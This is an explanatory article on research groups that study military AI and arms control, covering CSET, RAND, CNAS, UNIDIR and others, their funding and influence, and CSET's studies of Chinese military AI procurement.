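# Policy research groups on military AI and arms control: CSET and its peers, their work and their influence

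## The research groups and the policies they try to shape

Research groups that work on military AI study how armed forces use artificial intelligence and what rules should bind them. Here, a research group is any body that mainly produces policy analysis, whether a think tank, a university center, a contractor that works for one government department or a United Nations institute. One of the larger specialists is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in Washington in 2019. Some of its peers are much older, such as the US Navy's analysis center, which dates from 1942. Others are based in Geneva, Stockholm and Beijing. These groups have no power over weapons policy themselves and write mainly for people who have some, such as officials at the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), congressional staff and diplomats.

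### What the terms cover

Military AI means AI that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics and intelligence to selecting targets. It predates the current excitement about AI. *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET paper (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), counts early Tomahawk cruise missiles as an example. Before satellite navigation, these missiles found their way by matching terrain maps stored in their computers to the ground below.

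An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. This definition is close to the Pentagon's wording, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reproduces. The Patriot and Aegis air defense systems meet it when their operators switch them to automatic mode, in which they engage incoming missiles and aircraft on their own. Governments have not agreed on an international definition. Some writers class landmines as autonomous weapons, although a mine needs no AI; the Pentagon's policy excludes them.

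A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions, including targets, to a human who decides. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes between systems that describe a situation, those that predict what will happen next and those that recommend what to do. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested it in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, by 2022 the system let 20 people do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. By early 2026 every US combatant command had licenses for it.

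The difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems matters because their mistakes cause harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can attack it immediately, whereas the same error by a decision-support system causes harm only if somebody acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun add that this difference can shrink in practice, since a person who trusts the software too much may approve whatever it recommends. *Stop Saying “AI” (2026)* draws finer distinctions. It separates support systems that process intelligence from those that nominate targets, and separately discusses weapons that must finish an attack after losing contact with their operators.

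These disputes over vocabulary matter because a system's label determines which rule applies to it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, does not cover software that ranks targets for a commander. A research group that wants limits on such software has to argue for a new rule or a wider reading of an existing one.

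### Four kinds of research group

Independent think tanks, the most familiar kind of policy research group, are private nonprofits that choose their own subjects and raise money from several sources. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), founded in 2007 and bipartisan according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, has the longest list of work on military AI among the groups in Washington's defense circles that publish their project lists. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace cover foreign policy more broadly, with AI as one subject among many. These think tanks are called independent because they control what they write, but they can still take government money. CNAS, for example, lists a Pentagon AI office among its largest donors, along with Amazon and the arms maker Northrop Grumman.

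Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) are much closer to the state. A nonprofit, university or company runs each one for one or more US government agencies under a long-term contract. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counts 41 centers, most of them laboratories. The Pentagon sponsors ten, and five of those produce studies and analysis. The RAND Corporation runs three of the five: the Arroyo Center, Project Air Force and the National Defense Research Institute. CNA runs the Center for Naval Analyses, and the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) runs the Systems and Analyses Center. The five spent about $492 million of federal research money on all subjects in fiscal 2024, nearly half of it at IDA's center.

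A center gets access to data that an ordinary contractor would not see, including companies' proprietary data, and a contract of up to five years that the agency can renew repeatedly. The Energy Department has kept one laboratory under the same contract since 1964. In return, the center must avoid conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs to its sponsor and not use its access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. The sponsor must also approve each piece of work before it goes on contract. Analysts at these centers may therefore know more about a weapon program than anyone at a think tank, but they can use Pentagon money only for studies the Pentagon has approved. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)* notes that its offices ask each year for far more staff time than the ceiling allows. Oversight has been a recurring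 complaint. *Defense Research Centers*, by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that the Navy set up a central office to supervise CNA's center only in 2020.

University centers have more freedom to choose their subjects but less access. CSET belongs to Georgetown's School of Foreign Service and opened with a $55 million grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy. According to CSET's *Funding Policy*, its agenda comes partly from questions that policymakers send in and partly from its staff's judgment of what policymakers will need. A typical CSET paper, *AI for Military Decision-Making* (April 2025), describes the ways a decision-support system can mislead a commander and ends with measures a military unit could adopt. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco concede that classification limits what they know about systems now in use.

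University work elsewhere is more academic. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), from the University of Southern Denmark's Center for War Studies, reviewed both the technology and the debate about it. The University of Pennsylvania, Stanford and King's College London also employ scholars who write on military AI. The 15 University Affiliated Research Centers are a separate group that works for the Pentagon on terms much like those of the federally funded centers. One of them, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, nevertheless studied Maven jointly with CSET in 2024.

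International institutes serve more than one government. The UN General Assembly created the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in 1980, and UNIDIR (2025) says that it both publishes research and brings together governments, experts and civil society. It is autonomous within the UN and funded almost entirely by voluntary contributions. UNIDIR's *Funding and support* puts these at $12 million from 44 donors in 2025, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Its first global conference on AI, security and ethics drew more than 500 people to Geneva in 2025, and in June 2026 it gathered its AI work into a new center (UNIDIR, *A new home for AI governance*, 2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which works from open sources, is smaller than its reputation suggests, with around 100 people. SIPRI traces its origin to a 1966 decision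 of the Swedish Parliament and still receives a substantial part of its funding as a yearly grant from the Swedish government.

The most visible Chinese research group in this field is the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. CISS states that it "serves China's foreign policy and national security endeavors". CNAS, in Washington, similarly gives the advancement of "U.S. interests and strategy" as an aim of its research, so a reader who discounts CISS's work for its national purpose would have the same reason to discount CNAS's. Since October 2019, CISS and Brookings have held an unofficial dialogue on AI, a series of meetings of experts who have no authority to negotiate. There have been 14 rounds, according to CISS's *Research* page.

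The field is small enough that people in different groups read one another's drafts. Blanchard and Bruun thank Bode and Nadibaidze for comments on the SIPRI report, and the acknowledgements in the Danish review include Bruun. This probably improves the work, but it also means that groups that reach the same conclusion may not have reached it independently.

| Group | Founded | Host or base | Main funding | Typical product on military AI |
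|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2007 | Independent, Washington | Companies, foundations, governments | Reports on the safety of military AI and on US–China stability |
| CSIS | 1962 | Independent, Washington | Foundations, companies, US and allied governments | Studies of AI in current wars, such as Ukraine's |
| Brookings | 1916 | Independent, Washington | Endowment and donations | Unofficial dialogue with Chinese experts |
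| Carnegie | 1910 | Independent, Washington | Endowment and grants | Policy papers on governing military AI |
| RAND (its three Pentagon centers) | 1948 | Nonprofit, Santa Monica | Pentagon contracts | Commissioned studies and wargames |
| CNA | 1942 | Nonprofit, Arlington | Navy contract | Analysis for the Navy; studies of Russian military AI |
| IDA | 1956 | Nonprofit, Alexandria | Pentagon contracts | Studies of how to test autonomous systems |
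| CSET | 2019 | Georgetown University | Foundations and individuals | Reports on decision-support systems and on China's military |
| UNIDIR | 1980 | United Nations, Geneva | Voluntary gifts, mostly from states | Briefings for diplomats; a database of national AI policies |
| SIPRI | 1966 | Independent, Stockholm | Swedish government grant, project funds | Legal and technical comparisons for treaty talks |
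| CISS | 2018 | Tsinghua University, Beijing | State university | Unofficial dialogue; glossaries of AI terms |

### How campaign groups differ

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nongovernmental organizations, also publishes analysis and talks to diplomats, but it exists to win a treaty on autonomous weapons, and its analysis serves that aim. The Congressional Research Service counts about 165 nongovernmental organizations that have called for a preemptive ban. For example, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), which coalition member Human Rights Watch prepared for UN exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, sets out the organization's position on what states should do and warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it.

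Research groups usually avoid that commitment. CNAS (2025) takes no institutional positions, does not lobby and attributes each publication to its authors alone. SIPRI's governing board likewise disclaims responsibility for what its researchers write. Different authors at the same group may therefore disagree. Still, research groups often make recommendations, sometimes forcefully. *Beyond Targeting* urges the Pentagon to open up its data to decision-support software and adds that "now is the time to act".

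### The decisions at stake

Most of this work aims to influence a small number of decisions. Inside the Pentagon, the central text is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and took its present form in 2023. The department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Congress sets defense policy each year through the National Defense Authorization Act, and the fiscal 2024 act requires the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days. Export controls, the rules on what companies may sell abroad, affect military AI less directly, through the advanced chips that large AI systems need. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* project works on how the United States can keep its advantage in computing hardware. In Geneva, governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the CCW talks). Governments also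 issue nonbinding declarations, such as the one on responsible military use of AI that the United States launched in November 2023, which 58 states had endorsed a year later. A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), met most recently in February 2026. UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) records consultations in four regions to prepare for that meeting.

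The number of people who must agree to a change varies widely across this list. A few senior officials can change a directive, so persuading one well-placed reader may be enough. The CCW talks work by consensus, so a paper that persuades every delegation but one may change nothing.

### From money to decision

Before research can affect any of these decisions, somebody has to pay for it, researchers have to carry it out, and they or their findings have to reach the official who decides. Some of these steps are easy to see. The foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland paid for Blanchard and Bruun's comparison of autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. The report offered governments three options, each of which it called justifiable: bring decision-support systems into the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a new process for them, or make no special arrangement.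 Some contact with officials is visible too. SIPRI staff helped run three side events at the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026, a month after they hosted a closed meeting on how states and industry can work together on lawful military AI.

The last step is much harder to see, because a government that picks one of those three courses may have read the report or may have wanted that course all along. Research groups' own accounts rarely show which is true. UNIDIR's director, for instance, reports that the institute's recommendations on explosive weapons in towns and cities "were echoed" in the outcome statement of an international conference. The director's wording is careful, since the two texts would match just as well if the diplomats and the researchers had both taken the idea from somebody else.

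## Who pays for the research

Money for research on military AI comes mainly from foundations, wealthy individuals, government contracts, companies and foreign governments. Most research groups take more than one kind. US law does not require think tanks to name their donors, and the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* found that 18 of 50 prominent US think tanks name none. Groups that do name donors usually list them by range, such as $100,000 to $249,999, so readers can tell the minimum each donor gave but rarely the exact amount.

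### CSET and its first funder

Open Philanthropy launched CSET in January 2019 with a $55 million grant meant to last five years. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, mostly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, is unusually open about the reasons for the grant. The foundation's staff thought that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races, and they hoped that better advice would lower those risks. They also worried that it might be too early for anyone to give useful advice, and that a new center might attract regulation that did more harm than good. The grant depended heavily on the founding director, Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence agencies' research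 organization. If he left, the funder "would need to reconsider" its support.

Support for CSET grew in 2021, the year Matheny left. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support*, a page from the couple's foundation, records $8 million in January, while Matheny was still in charge. Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.92 million over three years that August. CSET, by then under Dewey Murdick, announced an increase of $42 million, which took its total funds for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million. The $42 million does not match Open Philanthropy's $38.92 million, but the funder's three grants add up to $101.9 million, which is consistent with CSET's total. Murdick thought the main benefit of such long grants was that researchers could choose the most important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables".

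CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) names 13 donors, a different set from its earlier funders. Craig Falls, an individual donor, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, each gave $1 million or more. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt gave between $100,000 and $999,999, as did the Hewlett, Smith Richardson and NobleReach foundations. Apple, the defense contractor Leidos and Forterra, which makes self-driving military vehicles, each gave less than $100,000, and the chip designer NVIDIA gave less than $15,000. The lower ends of these ranges add up to about $2.4 million, whereas Open Philanthropy's grants had averaged more than $14 million a year over seven years. The comparison is loose because the top range has no upper limit and CSET may have had older grant money left to spend.

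Coefficient Giving is not on the 2025 list, and the annual report does not explain why. The last grant may have ended, since CSET had announced funding only up to 2025, or a payment under an older agreement may not count as a gift made that year. The absence is not evidence of a quarrel or of a change of mind about CSET's work. The funder has not lost interest in the subject either, since CNAS lists Coefficient Giving among its four largest donors for the year to September 2025.

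CSET now names several mid-sized donors, where it once had one dominant donor. That makes it less vulnerable if one funder withdraws, but some of the new donors are companies with a direct interest in what CSET studies. NVIDIA sells the chips whose export CSET writes about, though its gift of under $15,000 seems too small to matter much. The million dollars from Google.org is harder to dismiss. CSET also offers a membership program, the CSET Forum, to companies, foundations and individuals who want to support it while "engaging more deeply" with its experts. Its stated rule is that it takes money from parties who share its interest in the subject and respect its intellectual independence, which leaves CSET to judge who qualifies.

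### Government contracts and grants

RAND is much larger. It took in $555.7 million in the year to September 2025, including $426.2 million from contracts and grants, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*. Federal agencies supplied 92 percent of the American part of that contract and grant money. The contracts and grants cover RAND's three Pentagon research centers, along with a great deal of work unrelated to AI or war.

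Philanthropy is the source of funding that is growing. Contributions to RAND nearly tripled in a year, from $32.7 million to $96.7 million. RAND says it needs gifts to study questions that may be too big, too complex or too new for its clients. Gifts let its researchers work on questions no agency has asked about, but donors restricted when or how RAND could use about three-quarters of the money.

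RAND has one of the stricter rules on conflicts of interest. The Quincy Institute reports that RAND refuses money from firms, or parts of firms, whose main business is supplying the Pentagon, so Lockheed Martin, for example, could not sponsor a RAND study of autonomous aircraft. As worded, the rule seems to allow money from technology companies for which the Pentagon is one of many customers, and such companies matter more to military AI than they did to earlier weapons.

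CNAS has no such rule. One of its largest donors is the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the department's adoption of AI. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency and DARPA, which funds high-risk military research, are also part of the Pentagon and gave smaller sums. The AI office may well want candid advice, but CNAS still takes its money while writing about how the armed forces should use AI.

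SIPRI's main funder is Sweden, which buys and sells arms but has no large stake in the rivalry between the United States and China. SIPRI's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) puts Sweden's core grant at a steady 28.4 million kronor a year. The Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Government to increase support to peace and security research* (2025) reports an additional 14 million kronor for 2025, an increase of about half if the core grant did not change. SIPRI raises the rest of its money project by project. Its named donors for 2023 include the Swiss foreign ministry, the UN's disarmament office, Taiwan's defense ministry and the US foreign aid agency, which the US government closed in 2025. A core grant pays salaries between projects, which presumably makes it easier to turn down a project with awkward conditions.

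### Companies and foreign governments

CNAS and CSIS each draw on all of these sources, and their lists of funders overlap heavily. The groups set the funding bands below themselves. CSIS's *Corporations* and *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government* lists are undated, while the CNAS list covers October 2024 to September 2025.

| Type of donor | CNAS | CSIS |
|---|---|---|
| Arms makers and defense contractors | Northrop Grumman ($500,000 or more); Anduril, Leidos, Lockheed Martin, RTX ($100,000–$249,999) | General Atomics, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX ($250,000 or more) |
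| Technology companies | Amazon ($500,000 or more); Google, Meta ($100,000–$249,999); Microsoft, NVIDIA, Scale AI ($50,000–$99,999) | Amazon, Qualcomm ($250,000 or more); Google, Microsoft, Oracle ($100,000–$249,999); Meta, NVIDIA ($50,000–$99,999) |
| Foreign governments | Japan ($250,000–$499,999); Taiwan ($100,000–$249,999) | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan ($250,000 or more); Australia, Norway, Qatar, United Arab Emirates ($100,000–$249,999) |

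Arms makers provide a modest share of CNAS's funding. Contractors gave it at least $1.42 million in 2024, according to the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026). Among think tanks that disclose their funding, only the Atlantic Council, also in Washington, received more. CNAS had a budget of $13.6 million in fiscal 2023, so contractors supplied about a tenth of what it spends. CNAS could survive losing any one contractor's money, but the contractors want similar things from the Pentagon, so an analyst who annoyed one might annoy several.

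Companies that join the corporate partnership program at CNAS get invitations, access to experts and a chance to take part in "select research initiatives". A company that builds targeting software can learn a good deal this way about what officials are thinking, without asking for changes to the research.

Of CSET's 13 donors for 2025, five also gave to CNAS: Hewlett, Smith Richardson, Leidos, NVIDIA and Richard Danzig. Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, also wrote *Technology Roulette*, the CNAS report that Open Philanthropy cited when it explained why CSET was needed. When CSET and CNAS reach the same conclusion, their work may have had some of the same funders and reviewers.

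### How money could change what researchers find

Money affects research first through the choice of subject. RAND says that requests from clients and grantmakers "largely" drive its topics. This influences which findings exist, though it doesn't make any of them false. If the agencies that buy decision-support systems also pay for most studies of them, one would expect more work on how to use such software well than on whether to buy it. Foundations also influence which subjects are studied. Open Philanthropy wanted more attention to accidents and arms races, and it paid for a center that would supply it.

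Self-censorship is harder to observe. The most direct evidence comes from a neighboring field, nuclear weapons policy, where Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas interviewed grant managers and current and former think tank staff. According to the Quincy Institute's summary of their results in *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, donors seldom censored anything outright, but nearly all the analysts interviewed said they had held something back to avoid alienating a funder. One grant manager said recipients know "they might not be funded next time around if they're very disloyal". The true rate of self-censorship is probably lower, since people who have felt such pressure may be more willing to talk about it. It may also differ among people who write about AI.

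Hiring can have the same effect, even when everyone writes sincerely, if a group employs only people who already agree with its donors. Egeland and Pelopidas call this "perspective filtering". CSET's founding is a mild and well-documented case. Open Philanthropy backed Matheny partly because it believed that he shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good and was unusually alert to the dangers of new technology. Helen Toner, who helped found CSET and became its interim executive director in 2025, had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy. None of this is improper, since foundations are supposed to back people they trust. But even a genuine guarantee of editorial freedom went to people the funder had already chosen.

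Outright payment for a particular report appears to be rare. The case critics cite most involves CNAS and the United Arab Emirates. In 2016 CNAS received $250,000 for a private study of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among states that restricts exports of missiles and large drones. The Emirates wanted armed drones, and the regime was an obstacle. According to emails that The Intercept obtained and the Quincy Institute quotes, CNAS's chief executive, Michèle Flournoy, sent the Emirati ambassador a proposal and asked whether it was "what you had in mind". The ambassador later praised the result. CNAS then also published a public report, which, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*, suggested that American reluctance to sell drones pushed buyers toward China and gave the Emirates as an example.

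Four years after the payment, the United States announced plans to sell armed drones to the Emirates. The study can't be credited with that decision, because nothing in the emails connects the two, the argument about China was common in Washington at the time, and arms makers were pressing it too. The emails do show that a donor approved the study's question before the research began.

CNAS's current rules would not obviously prevent a repeat. CNAS accepts gifts of $250 or more in writing, on the condition that it keeps "full control over any content" they pay for. It also refuses most anonymous gifts and says it will not represent any donor's interests. These rules give serious protection to an author who has a draft, but they do less to limit a donor's influence earlier, when the donor and a director agree on the subject.

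Access to a draft doesn't always give control over it, either. The Atlantic Council let the same ambassador comment on a report about US policy toward Iran. The author accepted some minor changes but kept the main argument.

CSIS relies more on disclosure. In 2022 and 2023 its researchers wrote about how the war in Ukraine had strained American munitions stocks and recommended measures that would have raised military spending. The reports did not mention that CSIS takes money from munitions makers. A spokesperson told the Quincy Institute that scholars' conclusions "are theirs alone" and that CSIS names funders in a report when they have paid for that specific report. If the work is paid for from general funds, readers have to look up the donors on the website, so a congressional aide who reads only the report will not see the donors who matter most to the institution as a whole. New America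 told Responsible Statecraft that donors do not direct or influence its research "in any way".

### What the Quincy Institute's numbers can show

Most of the recent counting of think tank funding comes from the Quincy Institute, itself a think tank that favors a less military foreign policy. One of its stated aims is to "expose the dangerous consequences of an overly militarized American foreign policy". It publishes Responsible Statecraft. It names its own donors and gives itself four stars out of five for transparency, the same score as CNAS and CSIS.

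Its study of the Ukraine debate covered 33 top-ranked foreign policy organizations. The researchers could identify donors for 27, and 21 of those took money from the Pentagon or its contractors. They then searched the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from March 2022 to January 2023 for mentions of the 33 in connection with American arms for Ukraine. Of the 1,247 mentions they found, 1,064, or 85 percent, were of groups that took such money.

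That figure depends heavily on what counts as defense money. It includes RAND (53 mentions), which refuses arms makers' funds and qualifies only because it works for the government, and the Carnegie Endowment (109 mentions), which gets less than 1 percent of its income from contractors. Without those two, the share falls to 72 percent. The contrast is also largely between think tanks and one human rights organization, because Human Rights Watch, which campaigns on the conduct of war, accounts for 118 of the 147 mentions of groups without defense money.

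The study also compared what the groups said, but its samples were small. It covered the ten latest publications on the war from leading think tanks and the ten latest press mentions of the five most-quoted ones. Groups with substantial contractor funding tended to recommend more weapons, while Carnegie wrote mostly about Russian politics and Human Rights Watch about war crimes. Some of that difference surely comes from the groups' different missions.

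The Quincy Institute's later public database, the Think Tank Funding Tracker, is more useful because it mostly adds up disclosed funding. It covers 50 think tanks from 2019 to 2023 and counts the lower end of the range when funding is disclosed as one. Foreign governments gave more than $110 million in that period, and large defense companies gave $34.7 million. The Atlantic Council received the most from defense companies, followed by CNAS with $6.6 million and CSIS with $4.1 million. The US government gave $1.49 billion, nearly all of it to RAND. In March 2026 the Quincy Institute extended the tracker to 75 think tanks and counted more than $25 million from foreign governments and $7 million from defense contractors for 2024. Canada was the largest foreign donor that year, at $4.4 million.

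These figures are minimums, and they leave out foundations and individuals. The tracker covers companies such as Northrop Grumman, but it would not include the $100 million from Coefficient Giving that built CSET. It is therefore an incomplete guide to who influences research on military AI.

The 2025 study states that none of the data "implies any sort of causation". But the press release for the 2026 update suggests that the money "might explain" why so many think tanks backed the American attack on Iran in February 2026, and it singles out the American Enterprise Institute and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies as supporters of war. Neither think tank names its donors, so the tracker has no figures on their funding to test the suggestion.

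Even if groups with more contractor money do favor more weapons, that correlation alone wouldn't explain why. Responsible Statecraft gives the example of CSIS, which has argued in favor of Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile shield, and has received at least $250,000 from each of five companies eligible for Golden Dome contracts. The companies may have moved CSIS toward that position, or they may equally have given because its missile defense experts already held it. Or the donations and the position may both result from CSIS doing a lot of work on missiles, which attracts both missile makers and people who believe in missiles. The second explanation would still be some cause for concern, because the money would help one view reach more readers than its rivals, even if it didn't change what CSIS wrote.

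Changes over time would be better evidence of donors' influence. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, stopped taking defense industry money in 2023, and the Quincy Institute found Heritage's later publications more independent. But Heritage's outlook may have changed first and led it to give up the money. CSET could provide a clearer test if its change of donors lasts. Somebody could classify its papers from before and after the change by subject and recommendation, and see whether work on accidents and arms races shrinks as companies replace a foundation that cared about both. Even then, a new director or administration might account for any difference.

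### The Pentagon money that went in 2025

In 2025 the Pentagon cut two of its main funders of research that was not tied to a current program. One was the Office of Net Assessment, a small office founded in 1973 to compare the long-term military strength of the United States and its rivals. Its research budget was about $20 million a year, and much of its work went to outside scholars and think tanks. Defenders valued it because it could study what war might look like in 20 years without first considering which service would benefit. Senator Charles Grassley had complained for years that the office paid contractors for studies of little use.

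Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed in March 2025 and called for a plan to rebuild it in line with the department's new priorities. A successor would replace what outside researchers lost only if it had the budget to fund work outside the department and the freedom to study questions beyond those current leaders ask.

The other source was the Minerva Research Initiative, which had given university social scientists grants for security research since 2008. Its grantees published their results openly. That same month the Pentagon said it was ending its social science research. It canceled 91 studies and expected to save more than $30 million in the first year.

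Together the two sources provided perhaps $50 million a year across all subjects, and only a small part of that went to work on AI. RAND's contracts are worth far more. Its income from contracts and grants barely changed in fiscal 2025, and the federal share of its American contracts rose from 89 to 92 percent. The cuts therefore hurt commissioned research much less than they hurt open-ended work. University groups and small think tanks now have to seek money for that work from foundations, companies or other governments.

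## CSET and its studies of Chinese military purchasing

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), post many of their smaller purchases online. One notice asks companies for bids, and a later one announces who won. CSET analysts have collected thousands of these notices, picked out the ones that concern AI and used them to work out what the PLA wants and who sells it. The notices are valuable evidence because outsiders have few other ways to see into Chinese military AI, but they support less than some of CSET's own summaries suggest.

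### Teams, tools and a new director

CSET described seven research teams in its annual report for 2025. The Applications team studies how armed forces use AI and runs CSET's work on Chinese military purchasing. Other teams cover cybersecurity, biotechnology, the governance of AI and the technical workforce. A team called Peer Watch follows Chinese technology transfer and China's pursuit of artificial general intelligence. The seventh is a data team, which most think tanks of CSET's size don't have.

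The data team runs the Emerging Technology Observatory, a public website of free tools. Its Map of Science groups research papers from around the world by topic, and its Supply Chain Explorer shows where China has learned to make its own chips and where the United States still leads. Another tool, AGORA, is a searchable collection of laws, regulations and other rules on AI. The team's newest effort, Project ATLAS, uses language models to extract details from scientific papers and spot new areas of research.

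CSET also publishes English translations of Chinese documents. Recent examples include a guide that urges Chinese officials to use AI for paperwork and surveillance, and a government statement rejecting American accusations that Chinese companies had copied US models. The procurement studies needed the same skills, and both reports thank CSET's translator, Ben Murphy.

Toner became interim director in September 2025, the month the first of the two reports came out. She had earlier sat on OpenAI's board (ChinaTalk, *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, 2025). Cara LaPointe joined as director of analysis that fall, and CSET set up a six-member advisory board that includes Alan Estevez, who oversaw US export controls as an under secretary of commerce. After a strategy review, Toner listed the American and Chinese technology industries first among the priorities for 2026, so the procurement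 work looks likely to continue.

### From a notice to a number

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines who supplies the PLA with AI. "Military-civil fusion" is the Chinese government's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defense work. The authors used 2,857 notices from January 2023 to December 2024, each announcing either the winner of a bidding contest or a purchase from a single chosen supplier. These were a small fraction of the procurement documents the PLA published in those two years, so most of the work was deciding which documents were about AI.

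The analysts first searched for a long list of Chinese terms, such as "neural network", "swarm" and "decision support". They then checked the titles of the resulting notices against two more lists, one of words that suggest AI and one of words that suggest something else, such as "hospital", "canteen" and "warehouse". Separately, GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified each notice using a written definition. If the keyword check and the model gave the same result, the analysts accepted it. Otherwise, a person read the notice and decided.

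This is a sensible way to sort more documents than a few people could read, but if the keywords and the model both misclassify a notice, nobody reads it. The title keywords include ordinary words such as "data", "software" and "server", and the definition covers any hardware that "may incorporate or enable" AI, so a routine order for servers could pass both tests. The authors checked part of the model's output by hand and call the method accurate, but they publish no error rate.

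The model also copied the title, price, winner and bidders from each notice. The analysts then looked up the 439 organizations that had won at least two contracts, using their websites and company registration records. Merging subsidiaries into their parent companies left 338 suppliers, which the analysts sorted into state-owned companies, research institutions (mostly universities) and "nontraditional vendors", their term for companies that do not report being state-owned.

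The PLA hired iFlytek Digital, a company from Hefei, to supply what CSET translates as an "Auxiliary Decision-Support System". The Chinese title begins with a character meaning "a certain", which conceals the system's name. The keyword search would count the contract as AI because "decision support" is on the list of AI terms and nothing in the title is on the exclusion list. But the title does not reveal which decisions the system supports, so it could recommend targets or schedule fuel deliveries.

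The classification of the supplier is also debatable. Until 2021, iFlytek Digital belonged to iFlytek, a large speech-recognition company that helped build surveillance systems in Xinjiang. The US government put iFlytek on its export blacklist, the Entity List, in 2019. iFlytek then sold its shares in the subsidiary to a group whose ultimate owners were iFlytek executives. Because iFlytek Digital does not report state ownership, it counts as a nontraditional vendor, and with 20 contracts it is the most successful one in the data. McFaul and colleagues explain this in a footnote and add that many vendors in the category almost certainly have hidden or informal ties to the state. The category is best read as companies that don't report state ownership, a wider group than independent private companies.

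### Who wins the contracts

The table covers only the 338 suppliers with two or more awards. About a quarter of all notices gave no price, so the values are incomplete. The number of state-owned companies and their contract total are calculated from the report's other figures.

| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts won | Disclosed value | Average disclosed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
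| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Nontraditional vendors make up 72 percent of these suppliers, but they won nearly half of the contracts and only about a quarter of the disclosed money. China's military AI industry therefore looks more open to newcomers when measured by the number of suppliers than by the money they won. Eleven of the 15 suppliers with the most contracts were state-owned companies or research bodies with long-standing ties to the military. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 contracts, and China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of radars and command systems, won 90.

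The findings on universities may be more useful to an official who has to approve a research partnership, because they suggest that a university's reputation had become a poor guide to whether it worked for the PLA. McFaul and colleagues compared the 51 universities in the group with a tracker from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which rates Chinese universities by their links to the military. The tracker rated 29 of them high or very high risk and 14 medium or low, and it did not include the other eight. East China Normal University, rated low, had won five AI contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles navigate. Beijing University of Technology, which was missing from the tracker, had won a contract for a prototype that helps swarms navigate together.

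Some of the other inferences are weaker. Nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they bid on, about the same rate as the other two types of vendor, and the authors take this as a sign that state-owned companies face real competition. The authors warn that each notice names only the three strongest bidders. The comparison also leaves out every company that won only one contract or none. If hundreds of small companies bid and lost while few state-owned ones did, the true success rates could differ widely.

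The evidence of growth is also thin, because it covers only two partial years. Some notices from early 2023 are missing, so the authors compared May to December of each year. The number of awards rose from 1,039 to 1,249, which they report as a 16 percent increase, though it works out at 20 percent. The disclosed value of the awards rose by 12.5 percent. McFaul and colleagues say they can't draw definitive conclusions from these figures, but about a page later they write that the PLA "significantly expanded" its AI purchasing.

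An earlier CSET study of PLA contracts, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), covered a few hundred AI contracts from April to November 2020, when AI made up about 1.9 percent of the PLA's public contracts. It estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The newer notices disclose $535.5 million over two years. This lower figure isn't evidence that spending fell, because it only adds up the prices that the PLA chose to publish, while the older figure is an estimate of all spending on AI.

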